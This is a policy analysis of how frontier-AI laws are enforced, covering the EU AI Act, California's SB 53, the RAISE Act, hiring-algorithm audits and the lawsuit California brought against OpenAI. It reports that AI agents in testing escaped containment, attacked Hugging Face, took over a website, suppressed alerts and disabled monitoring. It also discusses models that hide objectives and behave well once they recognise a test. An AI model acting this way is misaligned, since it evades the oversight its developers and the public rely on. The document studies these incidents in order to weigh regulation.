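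The Commission's tone had hardened by 11 September, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in response to particular incidents. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and where in the EU they had had effects. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

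By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no formal model evaluations, corrective orders, or fines. The only actions it had made public were warnings and requests for information. In the open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups asked the Commission to take further steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

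The investigation could fail because Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the think tank cep, concludes that the attack therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Lawyers whom Constantin cites make a similar argument about testing in general.

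There are two reasonable replies. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the attacking models, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a commercial product that OpenAI sells in Europe. The exemption may therefore protect only the unreleased model, though this depends on the dates, because GPT-5.6 was in preview until its full release in July. The second reply is that Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt.

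The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned this attack, so it probably does not count as real-world testing even though the agents reached the open internet. The Article 55 argument seems the strongest of the three. If a court rejected it, the AI Office would lose much of its authority over the period in which the 2026 incidents happened, however many staff it hired.

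### New York and Illinois

The office that will register large frontier developers is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The department has experience examining reluctant companies but little experience with AI models. It does not appear to have announced the office's budget or staff size.

The RAISE Act's funding method is promising because it makes developers share the office's costs. If the office hired 20 people at $250,000 each, including overheads, it would need $5 million a year, or $1 million from each of five registered companies, which would be a small expense for them. This funding also makes the office less dependent on the legislature's annual budget. But the act doesn't take effect until January 2027, so New York has no enforcement record yet. Illinois will have outside auditors from 2028, who could find breaches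 that journalists and employees had missed.

### Whether few cases mean weak enforcement

Defenders of these laws can say that enforcement always starts with few cases. The nearest European precedent is the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. Its main duties for those platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. According to Lawfare, none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, though platforms took compliance more seriously once the Commission began asking questions. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case.

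By this standard the AI Office is roughly on schedule, even though it has issued no fines, since it sent requests within weeks. But frontier developers replace their best models within months. If a case that began in October 2026 also took two years, the Commission would fine the company in late 2028 for practices involving a model that few people still used.

The excuse applies less well to California, which has had more time to act. The Midas Project's first complaint, made in February 2026, concerned the wording of two public documents. Ten months later, the public doesn't know whether the attorney general investigated the complaint, dismissed it or never looked at it.

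The lack of a public record doesn't show whether regulators are supervising companies quietly or neglecting to supervise them. The EU's technical dialogues leave no public record, and companies may well admit more in a private meeting than they would if they risked a fine. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

Some evidence suggests that the threat of enforcement may also change companies' behavior before officials use their powers. Before August, Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the cyber risks of its Claude Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because of the short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Regnier's warning that the Commission would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began. By June, according to Pisonero Hernández,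 Anthropic had offered the agency access. But OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model of its own, so competition for officials' goodwill could explain Anthropic's change equally well.

Developers' record on training-data summaries suggests that the threat of fines can't be relied on to secure compliance. Publishing a summary takes little effort, anyone can check it, and companies knew a year ahead when fines would become possible. Yet many developers published summaries that lacked detail, or published none, according to Euractiv, and the office had to send formal requests.

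Several kinds of evidence would help to separate quiet compliance from neglect, and officials could publish most of them without exposing trade secrets.

| Evidence | Suggests quiet compliance | Suggests neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data summaries after the August requests | Most of the missing ones appear within a few months | Gaps remain and no second request follows |
| Company frameworks after talks with officials | Vague promises become specific | The wording stays the same or weakens |
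| Cal OES's first yearly summary | It covers follow-up questions as well as the number of reports | It gives a low number and no sign that anyone checked |
| The attorney general's report on employees' tips | Some tips lead to inquiries | Tips arrive and nothing follows |
| Incidents that outsiders uncover | Officials already had a report | Officials learn of them from the press |

The last row is the most informative, because a company can't choose which of its incidents a journalist or a victim will discover. If officials already knew about nine out of ten incidents discovered this way, they probably also know about most of those that haven't become public. The few European cases so far are mixed. The Commission says it heard about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three break-ins before they became public. It knew about the RubyGems incident without receiving a formal report, but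 when it found out is unclear.

The German website is the hardest case to classify. Agents took it over in the spring, and OpenAI has since filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI may have complied with the reporting duty in May or June, months before anyone could enforce it, or it may have filed only after Reuters published the story in September, in which case press coverage rather than the regulator probably prompted the report.

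## Formal compliance and actual practice

Even if every developer published its framework and filed its reports on time, officials wouldn't know whether the models had become safer. Political scientists and sociologists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly in taxation, pollution control, schools and employment. Some attribute a law's weakness to the legislature, others to the regulated organisations or the courts.

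### Laws that reassure and laws that ask too much

In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the political scientist Murray Edelman argued that a statute can satisfy the public without giving it much. Most people don't follow a policy closely, so they take the passage of a law as a sign that someone is dealing with the problem. Organised groups keep following it afterwards and win the concrete benefits. One of his examples was the US federal income tax, which politicians defended as progressive while exemptions greatly reduced what many wealthy people paid.

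The legal scholar John Dwyer described almost the opposite case in *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990). In 1970, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to limit hazardous air pollutants with an "ample margin of safety". Legislators got credit for a strict law, but officials could not apply it as written. Many carcinogens have no known safe level, so a literal reading could have closed whole industries. The agency avoided this by regulating only seven pollutants in twenty years.

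SB 53 is closer to symbolic law as Murray Edelman described it, because Newsom presented it as a model for other states after lawmakers had removed its audits. Dwyer's argument applies better to the release bans in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, because officials had no accepted way to measure an "unreasonable risk" and so might never have stopped a release. The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risk could fail in the same way, although the code of practice gives officials something more concrete to enforce.

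### Policies on paper

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many policies because funders, customers and governments expect them. These policies make an organisation look legitimate, whether or not they help with its work. If a policy interferes with the work, managers keep it on paper and let staff carry on as before. Schools, for example, keep careful records of teachers' credentials but rarely inspect what happens in the classroom.

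Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of this gap in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation doesn't carry out its policy, as when a company announces a share buyback to please investors and never buys the shares. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy faithfully but does little to achieve the policy's purpose, as when a company sends every employee to anti-bias training that leaves its hiring decisions unchanged. Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to spread as outsiders demanded more evidence, since it is easier to prove that training took place than that it worked. An inspector who checks only whether a company follows its policy will miss this second kind of decoupling.

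The sociologist Lauren Edelman argues in *Working Law* (2016) that US employers largely wrote the standard by which courts judged them on discrimination. Civil rights law banned discrimination at work in 1964 but specified little about what employers had to do. Personnel managers and lawyers responded with anti-discrimination policies, training and complaint procedures. These became so common that judges began to treat their existence as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. In 1998, for example, the Supreme Court let employers defend themselves against some harassment claims partly by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment, and a complaint procedure became the usual way to show it. Edelman's argument applies even to employers who follow their procedures sincerely.

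### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test of these ideas because, like the frontier laws, it relies on documents that companies publish. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated hiring tools have had to get a yearly independent audit for racial and gender bias, publish a summary of it and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be. Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

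For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because a tool needs an audit only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in one of these ways, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds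 no audit and can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt. Their sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The audits that employers did publish were suspiciously favourable. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, and US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market would fail this test and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Withholding an audit may have been rational, because one continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while published evidence of bias could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

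For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Results were worse in this larger collection, where 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. They also found that an audit could follow the city's rules and still reveal little about bias. Some auditors tested a tool on invented data, in at least one case with scores from a random number generator. Others pooled data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the company that had published the audit.

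Missing data caused the most trouble, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Now add 100 applicants whose sex nobody recorded, and suppose they were all women. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 200 and their ratio would be 0.4. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.4. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others.

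The city could have prevented some of this with stricter instructions. Its rules specify what an audit must report, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's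 staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

The department didn't use the enforcement workbook it had written for these reviews, and it didn't consult the city's technology office, though it could have. The regulator therefore had its own gap between policy and practice, in addition to any at the employers.

SB 53 gives developers less room to exempt themselves, because its computing threshold applies regardless of how anyone uses a model. But since few developers disclose how much computing they use, an outsider might not be able to tell whether a company with large revenues and no framework was breaking the law or had stayed under the threshold. The attorney general has only a handful of companies to ask, though, compared with the many thousands of employers in New York City.

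### The White House commitments

In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. For each indicator, a company earned a point if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

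The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Scores were particularly low for the promise to protect model weights. The average for this promise is 17% in one part of the paper and 23% in another, apparently because Palantir gets no points in the first and full marks in the second. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67% on it, and Meta scored zero.

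Some high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and audio, but half of them made no such models and got the points automatically. The low scores are also uncertain, because companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A company with excellent but secret security would have scored zero on security. A company could also have earned points by describing a practice that its staff ignored.

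The study has no comparison with the period before 2023 or with companies that didn't sign the commitments. OpenAI's 83% therefore doesn't show that the commitments changed what OpenAI did, and some of the leading companies may have signed because they were already doing most of what they promised.

Wang and colleagues also read the companies' own accounts of their progress and sometimes disagreed with them. Meta cited material it had published about its models as evidence that it had kept its promise to share information about risks with other companies and governments. Salesforce cited its reward programme for people who report security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. The White House had not appointed anyone to check such claims. Unlike the employers Lauren Edelman studied, who had to persuade a judge, each company could therefore decide what its promise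 meant and announce that it had kept it.

### Decoupling in a safety framework

A frontier developer could fall short of its framework's purpose in several ways, and each needs a different kind of outsider to expose it.

| Problem | What it would look like | Who could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy–practice decoupling | The framework requires a test before release, and the company skips it | An employee, or an official with access to internal records |
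| Means–ends decoupling | The company runs every required test, and a dangerous model passes | Independent testers with better methods, or the victims of an incident |
| Firm-defined compliance | The company decides that an unclear rule doesn't cover its model, and officials accept this | A court or regulator that interprets the rule for itself |

The clearest public example of a developer not following its own policy is from 2025, when xAI released a model that exceeded the company's limit on lying. Complaints in 2026 allege that OpenAI also failed to follow its own frameworks, but OpenAI says its critics misread the documents, so those disputes are equally about who defines compliance.

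Under SB 53, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a legal framework that commits the company to less than its voluntary policy does. This differs from the pattern Meyer and Rowan expected, in which an organisation's official policy sounds better than its practice. Publishing a weaker framework is more honest than publishing a policy nobody follows, but even perfect compliance with it gives officials little reassurance.

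The process Lauren Edelman described has only partly taken place in frontier AI. Developers invented safety frameworks, California's legislature made them central to SB 53, and OpenAI has insisted on its own reading of its documents, but no court has yet accepted or rejected such a reading. A judge deciding whether a safeguard was "appropriate" would probably look at what other developers do, especially because SB 53 requires companies to explain how they incorporate industry best practice. If most developers had weak safeguards by then, a weak safeguard could seem adequate.

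The attack on Hugging Face is an awkward example of means–ends decoupling because it arose from the kind of test that safety frameworks call for.

### What behavioural tests can prove

For some risks, even a careful test may not support the claim a developer wants to make. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that testers can establish that a model has a dangerous ability by watching it use that ability, but cannot establish in the same way that it has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it conceals from its developer. A model that conceals such a goal throughout a test produces the same results as a model without one.

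The value of a passed test depends on how likely the test was to catch the problem. Suppose that an evaluator initially gives a model a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and that models without one always pass.

| Chance that the test catches a hidden objective | Probability of a hidden objective after a pass |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 1% |
| 50% | About 5% |
| 0%, because the model recognises the test and behaves well | Still 10% |

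The evaluator usually doesn't know which row applies. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so the chance of catching a hidden objective may be falling. Still, "cannot verify" is too strong if it means behavioural tests provide no evidence, because a model that hides its goals imperfectly will sometimes fail them. Seth and Sankarapu mostly accept this. They consider such tests adequate for many ordinary claims, and would revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

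The paper's account of the laws is less convincing. It compares 21 laws, guidelines and other documents, only four of which were checked against the original text. It gives SB 53 its worst rating for the gap between what the law presumes and what outsiders can verify, and wrongly implies that SB 53 has no civil penalties. More importantly, SB 53 doesn't require a developer to prove that its model has no hidden objective. A company could comply with tests that establish very little, so the law's problem is closer to requiring too little than to requiring the impossible. The paper's argument fits the EU code better, because the code requires a provider to justify its conclusion that the risk of losing control is acceptable.

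Evidence from inside the model might help. Researchers can train a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise when the model is being deceptive. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Outside evaluators rarely have the access this requires, so Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which evaluators would try to reproduce a developer's internal evidence on secure hardware, against thresholds fixed in advance, and publish the outcome even if they failed.

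The simpler parts of the pilot would work today on models with up to about 70 billion parameters, but the full version is not yet practical for the largest models. A developer could also train a model to satisfy the probe without making it safer, which would be another case of means–ends decoupling. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this danger and want several kinds of internal evidence to agree before anyone relies on them. If the evidence proves unreliable, they recommend that governments ask developers to support narrower safety claims. That seems right, though a government that can't get evidence of safety might also reasonably restrict the model.

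### When paper policies gain force

A law can change what companies do even when enforcement is poor. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York employers avoided automated hiring tools altogether because of Local Law 144. One employer in the Cornell survey used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. The law meets the definition of a binding constraint for these employers. It is less clear that applicants benefited, because human recruiters can discriminate too and nobody has to audit them.

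Because the department had written an enforcement workbook, the comptroller could criticise it for ignoring its own procedure, and the department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. Employers who treated their own audits as optional may now face enforcement, although the department has many other priorities, including subscriptions and hidden fees.

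Research on other laws suggests when formal policies change practice. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces over three decades for *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). Diversity training on its own did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Employers made more progress when they made a particular manager or committee responsible for the result, and training then worked better too. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examined industrial sites that had promised to police their own compliance with US air pollution law. Sites under heavy regulatory surveillance were more likely to keep the promise.

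Frontier developers have some of the people this would require. The EU code encourages companies to make an executive responsible for monitoring risk, and SB 53 protects risk staff who report violations. An employee who wants to delay a release can tell a manager that the company's framework requires the delay and that ignoring the framework is illegal, which is a stronger argument than personal concern. Outside watchdogs such as the Midas Project can make the same argument.

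Surveillance is the weaker part, at least in California. In New York, it took an outside auditor with access to the department's records to show that the department was missing violations. California's legislature could ask the State Auditor to examine Cal OES in the same way. The auditor could read the confidential incident reports and risk summaries and check whether anyone had asked the developers any follow-up questions about them.

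## Liability for false statements about safety

A company that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it takes a legal risk that a company with no framework avoids. If the company's description of how it manages a danger is false, officials, customers or investors may be able to sue. A law that only requires disclosure can therefore affect conduct indirectly, even though developers choose what to write.

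American privacy law developed in much the same way. A 2003 California law required commercial websites to post a privacy policy but let them decide most of what it said. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, treated broken privacy promises as deception. Facebook accepted an FTC order over such promises in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

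A company that has falsely described its safety practices can correct either the description or the practices. If it corrects only the description, the public gets better information but no extra safety. Liability makes models safer only when admitting the actual practices would harm or embarrass the company.

### SB 53's ban

California's SB 53 prohibits two kinds of false statement, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sets out. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make one about whether it has implemented its framework or complied with it. The attorney general would have to show that:

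1. the developer made a statement, which could be in an interview or a blog post as well as in a framework;
2. the statement concerned catastrophic risk, the management of that risk, or (for a large developer) its framework;
3. the statement was false, or gave a misleading impression even though it was literally true;
4. the error was material, which in other areas of law usually means important enough to affect a reasonable person's judgement.

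The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone believed the statement or suffered harm. But the ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer claims that its filter blocks 95% of attacks. If the developer relied on a careful test that later turned out to be flawed, the exception protects it. If its staff sincerely believed the figure but had never looked at the test results, the claim was honest but probably not reasonable.

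SB 53's ban covers only false statements about catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers therefore falls outside the ban. A false claim that a test environment has no internet access might too, unless the developer had presented the environment as protection against a catastrophe. The act's penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one can break the ban without risking a fine under the act.

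Companies are also harder to hold liable for promises than for descriptions. A promise to pause development is false only if the company never meant to keep it, so a later change of mind doesn't make it false. Anthropic therefore didn't breach SB 53's ban on false statements merely by dropping its pledge to pause.

However, the ban also covers voluntary documents. Anthropic lists its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework together on a page about its voluntary commitments. The legal duty to comply applies only to the framework, but a false description of current safeguards against catastrophe would violate SB 53 in either document. A developer that moves its numbers out of the framework therefore avoids only part of its legal exposure.

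### Other laws against false statements

Several older laws also apply, and they protect different people.

| Rule | What the claimant must show | State of mind | Who can sue | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management or the framework | Exempt if honest and reasonable | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
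| California's Unfair Competition Law, deception | A business practice likely to deceive the public | Irrelevant | Attorney general, some local prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | Court orders and restitution; for public prosecutors, up to $2,500 per violation |
| FTC Act, deception | A material claim, omission or practice likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably | Irrelevant | FTC | An order, then fines for breaking it |
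| Securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | A material false statement or half-truth connected with buying or selling securities; private investors must also prove reliance and a resulting loss | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investors | Damages, penalties |
| False registration statement (Section 11) | A material falsehood or omission in the document a company files to sell shares | Irrelevant for the company | Investors who bought those shares | Damages, limited by the offering price |
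| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied to the Commission | Intent or negligence | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Unfair Competition Law is the most flexible because it prohibits unfair and unlawful practices as well as deceptive ones, and a practice can count as unlawful if it breaks almost any other statute. The attorney general could therefore base a claim under this law on a breach of SB 53. A private claimant who tried this would face the objection that only the attorney general may sue for SB 53's penalties.

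Private claimants also have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, so they cannot sue merely because they are worried. Four nonprofits will have to meet this requirement. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies.

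The FTC can act nationwide, but under its general power it normally can't fine a company for a first deception. Facebook paid so much because it was already under an FTC order. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the FTC also can't go straight to court to recover customers' money under the provision it had long used to do so.

The EU's rule covers what a company tells the regulator. A company could be fined for giving the AI Office a misleading answer about model security, but not for making the same statement in a blog post, at least under this provision.

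### Vague praise and specific claims

Under most of these laws, a company can call itself "deeply committed to safety" with little risk. Courts call such language puffery because nobody can test it against the facts, and they assume that reasonable people don't base decisions on it. A claim like "We test every model for bioweapons capability before release" is riskier because someone can check whether the company did.

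The SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached, shows how a court may treat general and specific statements differently. In 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts that praised the company's security in general terms. The judge allowed a claim about a web page that described the company's password rules and access controls, because the SEC alleged that staff knew the description was wrong. The page was written for customers, but investors could also read it. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the company had committed fraud.

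A frontier developer's statements often fall between puffery and factual claims. The phrase "robust monitoring" is close to puffery on its own, but a court is more likely to treat it as a factual claim if it appears next to a list of what the monitor checks.

### California v. OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the most important test so far of whether assurances about AI safety can create liability. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation after the attack on Hugging Face. He served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November and accused the company of frustrating his inquiry.

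In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. It also allegedly said that it monitored them robustly and kept them in environments secure enough to prevent a breakout. The state calls these assurances misleading for four main reasons:

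- OpenAI removed safeguards from models during testing and used an environment with known weaknesses;
- it ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped;
- by its own account, it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later;
- it told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

According to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

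The escape alone doesn't prove deception, since a company can honestly describe good safeguards that are later defeated. The figure of 80 is more damaging, but how much more depends on when OpenAI promised constant oversight. It may have been mistaken if it made the promise before the first escape, but it would have much more trouble defending itself if it repeated the promise after the fiftieth. The exact wording also matters, because a claim of "constant" oversight can be checked against logs, while a claim that something is "robust" may not be.

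OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. The company pointed to its actions since July, including publishing a technical report, commissioning an independent one, notifying affected organisations and strengthening safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

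None of this answers the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own problem, not on whether other labs share it. OpenAI's later candour could reduce a penalty, but it would not make an earlier statement true. A comment to journalists isn't a legal defence, and OpenAI has better arguments. It could say that its assurances were too general to mislead anyone, or that its published documents had already revealed the weaknesses. In a February system card, for example, it acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact. Few customers read system cards, but those who read this one had less reason to believe that oversight was constant.

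OpenAI could also argue that it was contributing to a public debate, not advertising a product. Nike made this argument after an activist sued it over its statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002, California's Supreme Court rejected the argument four to three, because Nike had made factual claims about its own operations to potential customers.

### The role of SB 53 in the case

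SB 53 seems to play at most a supporting part in the complaint. The caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and California's public nuisance statute but not SB 53, though the state could still rely on the act as the basis for a claim of unlawful business practices. In the introduction, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds like a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a framework. But the introduction doesn't mention the act, and neither do the accounts by Boone, Smalley and Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

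Bonta had good reasons to prefer the older law. It has no exception for honest and reasonable mistakes, and it doesn't require a link to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. It also lets a judge order OpenAI to change its practices, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI said, because the state argues that the testing itself endangers the public.

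Smalley reports that the state wants an injunction, restitution for people and organisations that lost money, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. Boone adds that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up profits from the risky practices. Barmann also reports a claim for damages, but the caption lists none, and the Unfair Competition Law doesn't provide for them.

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $2,500, the maximum penalty per violation, in less than two seconds. Matching a $208 million gain from avoiding a delayed release would take 83,200 such penalties. A total that high is possible because courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation, under this law and a related one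 on false advertising. But if a court counted only the statements that OpenAI published, the total would be trivial.

Bonta repeated in a newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case has barely begun, and a defendant in California usually has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so a ruling on whether OpenAI deceived anyone is probably a long way off.

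Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over ChatGPT's safety for users, and it did not need a law about frontier models to do so. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten counts, including deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

### Anthropic's prospectus

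Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 greatly increased the number of investors who could sue it over false statements, although investors can sue private companies too. The listing also exposed the company to claims over its registration statement, which don't require investors to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

Anthropic's IPO filing contains far more warnings than promises. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes the length of the disclosures, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An amended version, which the four nonprofits cite, adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic incident. Investors who have read these warnings will find it hard to claim that Anthropic hid the danger.

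Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the danger of AI. He finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment problems mostly as ordinary ones, and understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. He also notes that Anthropic commits to embedding outside evaluators, but that its other proposals for slowing development depend on the rest of the industry. A court would probably not treat the filing's tone as fraud, but the commitment on evaluators is specific enough that it could support a fraud claim if Anthropic never intended to keep it.

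Warnings can also mislead. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors continue suing Facebook for warning that others "could" misuse its users' data. The investors alleged that Facebook already knew this had happened. An AI developer that warns investors that its models might act without permission should therefore disclose any times they already have.

Securities law protects investors' money, so it helps the public only when the public's interests coincide with investors' interests. If a company lied about its safeguards against bioweapons and the share price didn't move when the truth came out, shareholders would have no losses to recover. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic's filing offers little to anyone other than investors, and proposes a second prospectus about risks to the public.

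### One false sentence in three documents

Suppose the developer with $50 billion in revenue writes, "To prevent a catastrophic loss of control, we monitor every action our models take in internal tests." Its monitor misses 40% of those actions, and the managers responsible know it. The developer's legal risk depends heavily on where the sentence appears.

| Document | Most useful claim | Main difficulty | Possible cost |
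|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework | False statement, and failure to follow the framework | Proving what the monitor covered | $2 million, if a court counts two violations |
| Blog post for customers | Deception under the Unfair Competition Law | Deciding how many violations occurred | $2,500 for one; $250 million if 100,000 Californian readers each count |
| Prospectus | False registration statement | Showing that investors cared, and answering the claim that something else lowered the price | $1 billion, if 100 million shares sold at $100 fall to $90 |

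SB 53's ban covers the sentence in all three documents because the sentence concerns the management of catastrophic risk. The exception would probably not protect the company, since publishing the sentence without asking the managers who ran the monitor was hardly reasonable, even if the writer believed it. If the company also gave the sentence to the AI Office in response to a formal request, it could face an EU fine of up to $1.5 billion.

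The false statement exposes the company to the least liability in the document that SB 53 requires, unless officials also use another law. It exposes the company to the most in the prospectus, where shareholders can claim their own losses and their lawyers have a financial reason to look for the error. If the company had instead written "we take monitoring extremely seriously", it would face little risk of liability in any of the three.

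### Whether liability rewards saying less

This difference gives companies a reason to be vague, and it can suppress true statements as well as false ones. Suppose a developer could make $3 million in extra sales by publishing a precise description of its security. Its lawyers think there is a 10% chance that the description contains an error that someone will discover, at a cost of $50 million. The expected cost of $5 million exceeds the extra sales, so they advise against publishing, even though the description is very likely accurate.

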